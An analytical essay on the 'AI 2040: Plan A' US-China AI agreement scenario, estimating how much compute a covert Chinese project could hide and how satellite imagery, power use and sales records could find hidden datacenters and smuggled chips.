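Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Washington and Beijing first tell the few firms that design or make AI chips to sell new ones only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. They then trace existing chips. Most are in datacenters too large to hide, and investigators follow the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Nearly all existing chips then go to licensed datacenters, called "whitesites", where auditors from the other country install monitoring equipment. Alexander thinks engineers could have that equipment ready in one or two years.

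Plan A is much more permissive than MIRI's treaty. Companies can train increasingly capable models at the whitesites, up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as capable as the most brilliant humans and use them to work on AI safety and other problems.

Companies also have to publish their algorithms, though not their trained models, under a rule that "AI 2040: Plan A" calls Total Research Transparency. The rule lets each government see what the other's researchers are doing, and it makes new algorithms less profitable because rivals can copy them. But the staff of a covert project can read the published research too.

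### How many chips China could keep

The story's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its part of the plan competently.

In the story, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the interval corresponds to

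0.1% × 200 million = 200,000 H100e

1.4% × 200 million = 2.8 million H100e

In the branch of the story about a Chinese covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a comparable median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Readers of the supplement cite a median of 1.5 million H100e, or 0.75% of the total, three times the story's figure. One reply in the discussion pointed out that this median does not yet account for the chance of detection. That may explain some of the gap, but the story's project is still on the small side of the supplement's estimates.

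Alexander writes that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% is close to the top of the supplement's interval, so it makes sense as a cautious limit on what China could hide as a share of the world's chips. But he also applies the figure to China's chips alone, where 1.5% is too low. China has about 8% of the world's AI compute before the deal, according to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought. That is 16 million H100e, and 1.5% of it would be only 240,000, less than half of what the story's covert project has. At the top of the interval, China would be hiding the equivalent of more than a sixth of its own chips, so American inspectors could be sure of much less than 98.5% of China's compute.

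### From chips to megawatts

The covert project in the story has five times as many chips as the 100,000-chip example, so on actual H100s its computing hardware would draw about 650 MW. That is slightly more than Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site. But a project starting in 2028 would probably have newer chips. If efficiency rose 1.6-fold a year for the five years after the H100, the same computing capacity would need only

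650 MW ÷ 1.6⁵ ≈ 62 MW

The table applies both figures, and the 550 watts per H100e that Dean expected for the average datacenter in 2027, to each estimate of the project's size. All the power figures exclude cooling and losses.

| Estimate | H100e | Share of world | On H100s (MW) | At 550 W per H100e (MW) | After five years of 1.6-fold gains (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% | 260 | 110 | 25 |
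| Covert project in the story | 500,000 | 0.25% | 650 | 275 | 62 |
| Median before detection | 1,500,000 | 0.75% | 1,950 | 825 | 190 |
| Top of the interval | 2,800,000 | 1.4% | 3,640 | 1,540 | 350 |

A single site drawing 650 MW would need its own power station or a major grid connection, and foreign analysts with satellite images would have a good chance of noticing it. At 62 MW, it would use about as much electricity as 50,000 American households. That is normal for industry, so analysts who relied on electricity use would have to rule out a very large number of factories and commercial datacenters. The search would depend much more on chip registries, sales records and informants.

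The lowest figures are probably too low. Colossus 2 came into service about three years after the H100 but needs only a third less power per H100e, whereas gains of 1.6-fold a year would have cut power per H100e by three-quarters. At the 40% a year that Epoch AI reports for AI hardware in general, five years of progress would reduce the power use of the story's project to about 120 MW. Chinese chips would need more. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, 500,000 H100e would draw more than a gigawatt. Once the deal had cut off the supply of new chips, the project would have to keep using its old ones, so its power use would stop falling and inspectors would have years to look for it.

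### Why the project needs a decade

Even half a million H100e would complete a training run of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, assuming the same speed and utilisation as in the 100,000-chip example. That is about three times the estimate for Grok 4. But Alexander reports that China's hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce an AI that gave it a decisive military advantage.

One reader was baffled by how slowly the covert project advances. By the reader's reckoning, it reaches superintelligence in about 2044. The deal takes full effect in early 2030, roughly a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence, so the project apparently needs well over ten years to do one year's work. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. About half of the world's 200 million H100e are doing AI research,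 200 times as many as the project has.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Davidson cites the authors' estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, about five times as fast. Suppose that the leading company in a race would have a fifth of the world's compute, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, and use half of that for research. It would have 20 million H100e for research, 40 times the covert project's total, and the project would be slower by a factor of

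5^(log₁₀ 40) ≈ 13

One year's work would therefore take thirteen years and end in about 2043. It would take about six years with the median of 1.5 million H100e, and about four with 2.8 million. So a project with a hidden stock near the top of Plan A's interval could become dangerous well before 2040, unless Plan A's full model gives slower progress for small projects than this rule of thumb does.

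Worn-out hardware would slow the project further. Another reader thought that most GPUs fail after about five years of use, and could not remember the supplement addressing this. If GPUs do fail that quickly, a thirteen-year project would have to replace its chips twice, and inspectors at the chip factories would be looking for such purchases.

Better algorithms would help the project much more than worn-out chips would hurt it. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold saving in compute each year. If outside researchers kept publishing at that pace and the project could use everything they found, its chips would in effect triple in number every year, and the thirteen years of work would take about three. If regulators halved the pace of discovery, the project would still finish in about five.

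"AI 2040: Plan A" calls for the legal projects to advance mostly by adding chips, because a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a datacenter. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AIs to keep learning while they work, and the narrator says this would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. The two governments eventually agree to ban the technique, but the company's early results are already public by then, so the ban can only stop other legal projects from developing them further.

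In "AI 2040: Plan A", the deal begins about a year before AIs can take over programming at AI companies. One author thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after that point, because China would already have very capable AI researchers to run on its hidden chips.

The authors do not expect the project to stay hidden for thirteen years. Because the story has lie detectors and better ways to monitor AI use by 2040, they are very confident that no covert project exists by then. They think someone would very likely find a project of that size even without these inventions, though they are less sure of this. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and the authors say they remain substantially uncertain and that more work could improve the estimates a good deal.

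### A far more efficient algorithm

All these estimates assume that a dangerous AI needs an enormous amount of computing power. One critic in the discussion with the AI Futures Project doubts this. He thinks that if researchers can communicate freely, they will probably discover and publish a method that makes an AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware, so restricting giant datacenters will not be enough to prevent extinction.

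The human brain provides some support for this objection. On one common estimate, a computer would need about 10¹⁵ operations a second to match a brain. An H100 performs about twice that many on 8-bit numbers, so 500,000 H100e could in principle run a million such minds. People also learn from far less data than today's AIs do. Nobody knows how to write a program that learns as efficiently as a person, but brains show that it is physically possible. The story's covert project would have ample hardware for such a program, and so would a much smaller project that no search for chips could find.

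The critic wants almost the reverse of Total Research Transparency, with governments restricting AI research much as they restrict work on nuclear weapons and military radar. Researchers would need security clearance, sharing certain discoveries would be a crime, and the US and China would each place officials in the other's laboratories.

The AI Futures Project replied that such restrictions would have benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another participant raised a deeper problem. He or she argued that officials from both governments would learn of any breakthrough, so each government could run the new AI without the other knowing. The critic conceded that this would be very bad and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even then. He thought secrecy would mainly delay the discovery.

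Defenders of Plan A also think the discovery is unlikely to come from a small laboratory. One of them estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning new methods work well only with a great deal of compute. If so, most published research would be little use to a covert project, and my calculation of three to five years would be too short. But a single discovery that works without much compute would be enough to defeat this objection.

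Transparency alone might not slow research much either. Dean, who also worked on Plan A, accepted in a podcast interview that companies might attract good researchers by letting them publish. He concluded that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators. Alexander accepts that the problem gets worse with time. Once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university department's equipment, he writes, the two countries can no longer make a deal that works without trust, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. He would rather finish the deal's work within a decade or two than try to stop progress in computing.

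### Davidson's dry tinder

Adding chips instead of improving algorithms is also risky. Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden buildings. By his reading of Plan A's figures, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapses, anyone with a large share of those chips can use them to improve AI. If each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, it would be 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

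The same growth makes the covert project less important. If the world's stock grew from 200 million H100e to 20 billion, the project's 500,000 would be 1/40,000 of the total, and the legal AIs would be far better placed to defend against anything it produced. The downside is that a government no longer needs a secret datacenter to cheat, because it can take over a whitesite that everyone knows about.

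The extreme speeds are doubtful. One reader of Davidson's essay objected that some steps take a fixed amount of time, however many chips are available. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, researchers have to wait a week to learn from it. But even an intelligence explosion lasting several weeks would leave governments little time to negotiate.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues address the problem with "mutually assured compute destruction". Under this arrangement, the United States puts almost all its datacenters in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips stop working unless they keep receiving coded permission from the other country. If either side catches the other cheating, it withholds permission and destroys the other's datacenters.

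Davidson doubts that either government could react fast enough. The cheater might need only a few days, and could copy its best models elsewhere before the attack. He doubts even more that the victim would want to attack. A country that destroyed its rival's datacenters would expect to lose its own in return. To prevent a quick recovery, both would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate. Under the deal it has a little more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much in the reserves that each country keeps out of the other's reach.

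This objection to the threat is strong and hard to answer. Davidson suggests that governments might program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the datacenters without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

He would prefer to start instead by freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if necessary, but would find it very hard to give up chips that were earning money. He concedes that this would help covert projects, since algorithms can leak, unlike chips. Better security would reduce the leaks, and companies could favour methods that run badly on small or unusual hardware. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of Plan A based on limiting compute might be competitive with its own and easier to enforce. The choice depends largely on whether a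 hidden cluster or a broken deal is the greater danger, which neither side claims to know.

### Dismantling the chip industry

Some readers would go further than Davidson. One proposed that the two countries destroy a large share of the existing GPUs, the most advanced chip factories and their machines, and disperse the engineers. He expects that if the agreement later broke down, governments would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AIs again.

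The AI Futures Project thought that having the world give up its AI chips might be as good as Plan A or better, but saw a risk from covert projects. A covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little advantage in a world full of legal AI. In a world without legal AI chips, the same project might slowly improve its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold and be close to superintelligence by 2040, while diplomats were still arguing about how to restart AI development. The AI Futures Project acknowledged at the end of its reply that the answer wasn't obvious either way.

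The reader was less worried about this. He put the chance that spies would find the project at over 70%, and expected that countries willing to blow up their own chip factories would then bomb it. Even a very capable AI would probably have to build robots and factories before it could threaten anyone, and these would stand out in a world without much computing. Under Plan A, by contrast, it could try to seize datacenters, robots and drones that already existed.

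I find this more persuasive than the authors' reply, provided the hidden AI really does need factories. This approach is also more practical, because chips and factories are physical objects, which governments have more experience controlling. To slow algorithmic progress, regulators have to judge which of many new methods are dangerous while companies in several countries press them to be lenient. The reader doubts that they could slow it by more than half.

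### Ambiguous evidence and the decision to act

The supplement estimates how much China could hide without leaving *unambiguous* evidence. American intelligence might well have ambiguous evidence, such as a missing shipment or an engineer who changed jobs without explanation. Washington would then have to decide how sure it needed to be before acting.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, argues that Plan A has no procedure for such decisions and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The scenario describes in detail how the two countries could destroy each other's datacenters but barely explains how they would settle a disagreement before that. When the Chinese company makes its discovery about learning, the American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban.

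He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air. A dangerous AI project gives no such signal, so governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree. Governments might also suspect that a rival who invoked the danger really wanted to wreck their economy. China, for example, might attack because its own economy depended less on GPUs. A hidden cluster would be even harder than the cases he discusses, because the two sides would also disagree about whether it existed.

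One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still preferred to let governments decide case by case. He invited critics to propose a better arrangement, and argued that even a loose deal, with open research and a mutual threat, would improve on the current situation. The critic answered that the countries would not sign such a loose deal. The critic has the stronger argument. MIRI's treaty, by comparison, at least sets out who decides on inspections.

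China's consent is uncertain for other reasons too. *AI 2040: Plan A* expects Beijing to want a deal because it is losing the race. The critic doubts that China's leaders will feel so desperate, given their country's lead in batteries, robots and electricity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports a related worry that China would refuse any deal that kept it behind, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. He thinks these positions look irreconcilable now, but that a crisis could change both governments' minds, as the pandemic did in 2020.

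The monitoring needed to find cheaters has also drawn criticism. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, warned that taps on datacenter networks would give governments the tools of repression. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the American government can already see what happens in datacenters, and that the taps would let the public and other countries see it too. But a government that has to demand records from a company, and give a reason, has less power than one with permanent access to the hardware. The authors have offered to allow much more private use of AI, and said the plan would still work reasonably well.

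Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people and AIs working together on safety to settle on wrong answers, a problem that has little to do with cheating. He still thinks an attempt might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut down AI development completely, and he calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen.

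## Finding large datacenters from satellite images and power use

Plan A and MIRI's treaty both assume that governments can find large datacenters without help from the owners. Intelligence agencies do not publish how good they are at this, so the best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, which has no inspectors or secret sources. Its researchers buy commercial satellite images, read permits and news reports, and estimate how much computing power each site has. They had plenty of documents for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, but depended much more on the images for Huawei's datacenter in Horinger, Inner Mongolia.

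### Leads and permits

Epoch AI's researchers usually start with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. Abilene was already in their older list of GPU clusters. They learned of Amazon datacenters in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. They knew that some were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the area until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon site they had already studied in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus datacenter in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

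From above, a datacenter can look like a warehouse or factory, so the researchers look for a combination of equipment around it. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, are boxes without fans, lined up beside the building. There should also be a substation, where power arrives from the grid. In the United States this is usually an open grey lot full of steel frames and cables, but in China it is often inside a building.

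In the United States, datacenters with diesel generators or gas turbines normally need an air quality permit because these machines pollute the air. The application may include blueprints, the owner's name and the capacity of each generator. Backup capacity was once a fairly good guide to a site's peak power demand, but many of the largest AI datacenters now install much less backup than they would need to keep everything running. Permits also describe plans, which can change, and many governments don't publish them.

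Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are detailed enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

### From fans to chips at Abilene

In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explains that the team concentrates on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power. Close-up images of Abilene show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which the researchers recognised as air-cooled chillers. To estimate how much heat such a unit can remove, they use a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Its inputs are the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate:

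IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system has to remove along with heat from the IT equipment. The estimate of facility power is IT power multiplied by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and from these the model predicts a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit puts the towers' water flow at 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, every three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts of heat:

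144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The model is not always this accurate. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where the researchers had another estimate, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. This comparison makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because they had adjusted the model using the same reference data.

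Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a similar mistake with a more plausible result could easily go unnoticed.

Abilene was easier because the researchers could compare six estimates. Some came from direct reports of the site's power, others from the models for cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy figure. If the buildings contain Nvidia's GB200 systems, whose GPUs use up to about 1,200 watts each, the facility needs 2.44 watts for every watt the GPUs use:

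147 MW ÷ (2.44 × 1,200 W) ≈ 50,000 GPUs

Each of these GPUs is worth about 2.5 H100e, so one building holds about 125,000 H100e and the campus's eight buildings hold about a million. Epoch AI's own estimate is 1,019,000. Assuming 190 MW per building would give 65,000 GPUs per building instead of about 50,000, so even at a well-documented site the estimate varies by almost a third depending on the source.

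### Moving fans at Horinger

A finished building may still be empty, so analysts also need to know whether the machines are running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to see which equipment is giving off heat. At Horinger, the researchers found clues in ordinary satellite images. One shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts". A satellite camera can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour. Cars were also parked outside one of the buildings.

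*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a campus with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The North zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two. One of its roofs has three towers and a few small chillers, another has no visible cooling, and nothing had changed there for at least six months. AI racks give off much more heat than ordinary ones, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone probably doesn't house powerful AI chips. They counted only the four buildings with dense cooling in the other two zones.

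The table shows how they got from those buildings to an estimate of computing capacity.

| What they estimated | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IT power the four buildings could support | 286 MW | Cooling equipment in satellite images |
| Share of racks in use | About 76% | A reported figure for the whole Horinger New Area |
| IT power of the three running buildings | 170 MW | The figures above, plus vapour, moving fans and parked cars |
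| Chips in those buildings | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Huawei's estimated sales four months before each building opened |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100e (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000) | Huawei's disclosures about chip speed |

Only part of this estimate comes from observing Horinger. Outsiders cannot see how many racks are full, and the 76% figure covers a whole development area that includes other datacenters. The chip types are also assumed, though reasonably, since Huawei makes its own AI chips. But if the three buildings contained chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the same 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100e, well above the top of the interval. Analysts who found a datacenter with an unknown owner would have to allow for either kind of chip.

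Cottier and Bye checked their estimate against Huawei's total sales. Horinger would have used about 11% of the 910C chips available by August 2026, which they find plausible. Their interval spans a factor of four, but even its upper end is a small fraction of Colossus 2's capacity, so they can be confident that Horinger is far behind. The estimate would be too imprecise to check whether Huawei was obeying a limit of 100,000 H100e.

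The campus probably serves many users. Cottier and Bye infer that much of it is for AI because Huawei documents describe servers designed for large models. Epoch AI had seven high-resolution images of the site, the latest from August 2026, so the November estimate depends on the assumption that nothing important changed in between. A local government announcement suggests that builders finished the fourth building by late September, and Epoch AI expects it to start running in December. The campus could grow to 50 buildings, according to one report, but Epoch AI has not been able to confirm this.

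### Checking what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how much ordinary satellite photographs can add to what companies say. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database, studied a datacenter under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis.

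The company Khazna announced the Ajman project in October 2024, with 20 halls of 5 MW each, and said that work had begun. Images from that month are consistent with this. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from eighteen days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, a date the author considers much more realistic.

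The author identified three substations at Memphis. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one, and the author inferred that another of about the same size could supply as much. The utility's plans for the site support this inference.

According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but photographs taken from a hired aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35, which the author calls a clear violation. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and an image from October shows 12. Satellites could have taken the April photographs, but the outcome also depended on residents being free to hire aircraft, compare the pictures with public permits and complain.

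The study covers only two sites, Ajman and Memphis, and both were already known, so it is weak evidence about finding unknown datacenters. It does show that images can expose a false statement about a building. Khazna claimed more progress than it had made, and a photograph of unfinished foundations disproves that claim. But a government breaking a treaty would be more likely to deny that the building was a datacenter, which a photograph of the exterior may not disprove.

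According to the Federation of American Scientists study, satellite photographs are better for following construction than for finding datacenters or monitoring what happens inside them. Even a very large site may look too generic to identify unless analysts already know where it is. Clouds can also block the view, and a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars. Images taken before the roof goes on may show how the builders have laid out the floor for racks, which helps analysts estimate the capacity of the finished hall.

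### Infrared and electricity

Infrared images may reveal a datacenter by its heat, even if the building's shape is not recognisable. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider these images especially promising because the heat from large numbers of chips is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart add that a working datacenter may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since its chips and cooling run constantly.

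Many thermal satellites cannot image small buildings clearly. Each pixel from Landsat-8's thermal camera covers an area 100 metres square. A building for 10,000 H100e might cover 2,000 square metres, a fifth of that pixel, so its heat would blend with that of its surroundings. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite that SatVu launched in March 2026, has pixels 3.5 metres across, so the same building would fill about 160 of them. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, that should be enough to show useful heat signatures, but the study leaves testing this to future research. Even with a clear heat signature, a warm building could be a glassworks or a large bakery rather than a datacenter.

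Electricity use can help narrow the possibilities, because a datacenter's demand is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could get grid records through espionage or install devices to measure the load, noting that economists already use energy consumption to check China's reported growth. However, refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges, cryptocurrency mines and many factories also run around the clock. Analysts can't determine from electricity use alone whether machines are mining bitcoin or training a model. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an American government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

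Wasil and colleagues also propose estimating a site's total FLOP from its energy use, though they expect this to catch only large violations. The estimate depends heavily on which chips the site uses, as the comparison between Horinger and Colossus 2 shows. It also includes work that a treaty might allow, such as answering users' questions.

Power lines are visible even to people without access to the grid's records. Scher and colleagues note that free satellite images show the transmission lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as a large datacenter. They doubt that any large datacenter currently gets its power through buried lines. A site that generates its own power may not appear in a utility's records, but its generators can be photographed. Gas turbines have exhaust stacks and large air intakes, which allowed analysts to count the turbines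 in Memphis. A datacenter at an existing power station is harder to spot because heavy electrical equipment is normal there.

### Small sites and ambiguous buildings

Epoch AI concedes that it will miss obscure datacenters and that the many sites under 100 MW could together have significant computing power. The Federation of American Scientists study also focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. But according to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites should be able to find datacenters as small as about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e, if no one is trying to hide them.

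Cooling explains that figure. A site with 10,000 H100e needs an array of cooling towers or large chillers, which would look odd beside a building of 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A datacenter with 1,000 H100e can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket. One with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container and needs only the kind of air conditioning found on almost half of American commercial buildings.

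An experiment by the researcher Joshua Clymer gives this some support. He built a program to recognise datacenters in satellite images, and it found every one above 10 MW in his sample. It missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample included none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results do not show exactly where detection starts to fail. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

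A program that finds every datacenter in a sample is useful only if it also avoids raising too many false alarms. If analysts searched 100,000 large buildings for one hidden datacenter, and the program wrongly flagged 1% of the others, they would have about 1,000 buildings to investigate. Infrared images and electricity records could shorten the list, but analysts might still need inspectors or informants to settle the last cases.

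Scher and Thiergart warn that satellite photographs are unlikely to distinguish AI datacenters from other datacenters, and may not distinguish them from other industrial buildings. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might send inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that none has secretly become a datacenter. That is feasible because smelters are few and very large, but inspecting every building that draws 10 MW would be much harder.

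Some ordinary commercial datacenters are already hard to assess from satellite images. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings, though its researchers expect the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. Analysts looking only for freshly cleared land would also miss reused buildings, such as the former appliance factory where xAI installed its first Memphis cluster. They would have had a better chance of noticing the new substations, chillers and turbines outside the building there.

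### Underground and under water

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects satellite, aerial and infrared images to help find hidden datacenters, especially when inspectors can follow up on suspicious sites. But it says that underwater datacenters, and others whose owners hide them well and keep their work secret, would be hard to find this way. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with underground sites. Signs of tunnelling, like those at Beijing Military City, would not establish what is underground, so analysts would also have to look for the power supply and the places where heat escapes.

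The underwater datacenters built so far are small. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran a sealed capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, which drew 240 kW. A partly submerged datacenter near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that a site with 100,000 H100e would need 150 to 200 MW, at least 65 times as much as the one near Shanghai.

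They conclude that a rich state could supply that much power and cooling underwater, but would find repairs very difficult. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians in an ordinary datacenter can simply replace a faulty cable, but in existing underwater designs a ship must lift the whole capsule out of the sea before anyone can repair a machine. The operator could instead install many spare machines and connections, but that would cause a serious delay.

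Once running, an underwater datacenter could be very hard to find. Teague and colleagues think thermal satellites would probably detect it only in shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. To confirm the source was a datacenter, a state would probably have to survey the seabed with sonar, and it would need the other side's permission to do this openly.

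Building an undersea datacenter would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that a large site needs. Teague and colleagues estimate who could make the pressure-resistant hulls by counting the countries that can build full-sized submarines, of which there are between 14 and 17. Satellites can watch both the ships and the shipyards, and repair visits would give analysts more chances to spot the site. But a cable might not arouse suspicion if it was laid before a treaty took effect or looked like part of an ordinary commercial project. Teague and colleagues judge the sea a much less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can reach the machines and construction attracts less attention.

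### What the coverage figure measures

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) announced the database with 13 American sites. These held about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100 equivalents that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, or roughly 15%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share at 44% across 86 sites for September 2026. By 3 December the estimate had reached 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

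Most of the computing missing from Epoch AI's data is probably not secret. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and is still expanding its coverage outside the United States. The 46% figure is therefore not the chance of finding a secret datacenter. Calculating that chance would require knowing how many hidden datacenters exist and how many of them the researchers had found. Abilene and Horinger don't provide this information, because OpenAI and Huawei both operate openly.

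Even datacenters that aren't secret can be hard to count. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total datacenter capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. It attributes this partly to a lack of company filings and to sources that are mostly in Chinese. Its own count includes more than 1,000 facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts.

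A government hiding a datacenter would try to prevent the announcements, news reports and public permits that start most of Epoch AI's searches. But intelligence agencies have better satellites, intercepted communications and informants, and they can look for one suspicious site without mapping the whole industry. So it is hard to say whether they would be better or worse at finding a hidden site than Epoch AI is at finding open ones. *How to Catch a GPU* says that hiding 100,000 H100 equivalents would be difficult but does not rule it out, and it calls the question under-investigated.

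Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team looks for ways around a verification system so that others can strengthen it. A simpler first test would be to give analysts satellite images of a large region, without any announcements or permits, and count how many of its known datacenters they find. They would probably miss some very large ones, judging by the doubts raised in the Federation of American Scientists study about finding sites from scratch.

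## Smuggled and untracked chips

Satellites can find a datacenter only once someone is building it, but a secret builder also needs chips. Very few companies make them, so a government might be able to stop a rogue datacenter by controlling sales. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. These controls are the best available test of whether a determined buyer can get chips that the seller's government wants to withhold, although they are not an AI treaty and many of the Chinese companies that evade them probably want the chips for ordinary business.

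### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates, one based on how chips leave legal trade and the other on how dealers sell them in China.

For the first, they collected allegations from indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025. These add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and almost nine-tenths of that computing capacity comes from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Some allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. On the other hand, much smuggling goes unnoticed. In simplified form, the calculation is

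smuggled total = alleged amount × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI's median for the share detected is 25%, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose that about 150,000 of the alleged 282,000 H100e really reached China. The total would then be

150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000 H100e

The estimate would be 1.5 million with a detection rate of 10%, and under 200,000 with a rate of 80%. Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random values for each uncertain input. This gave a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

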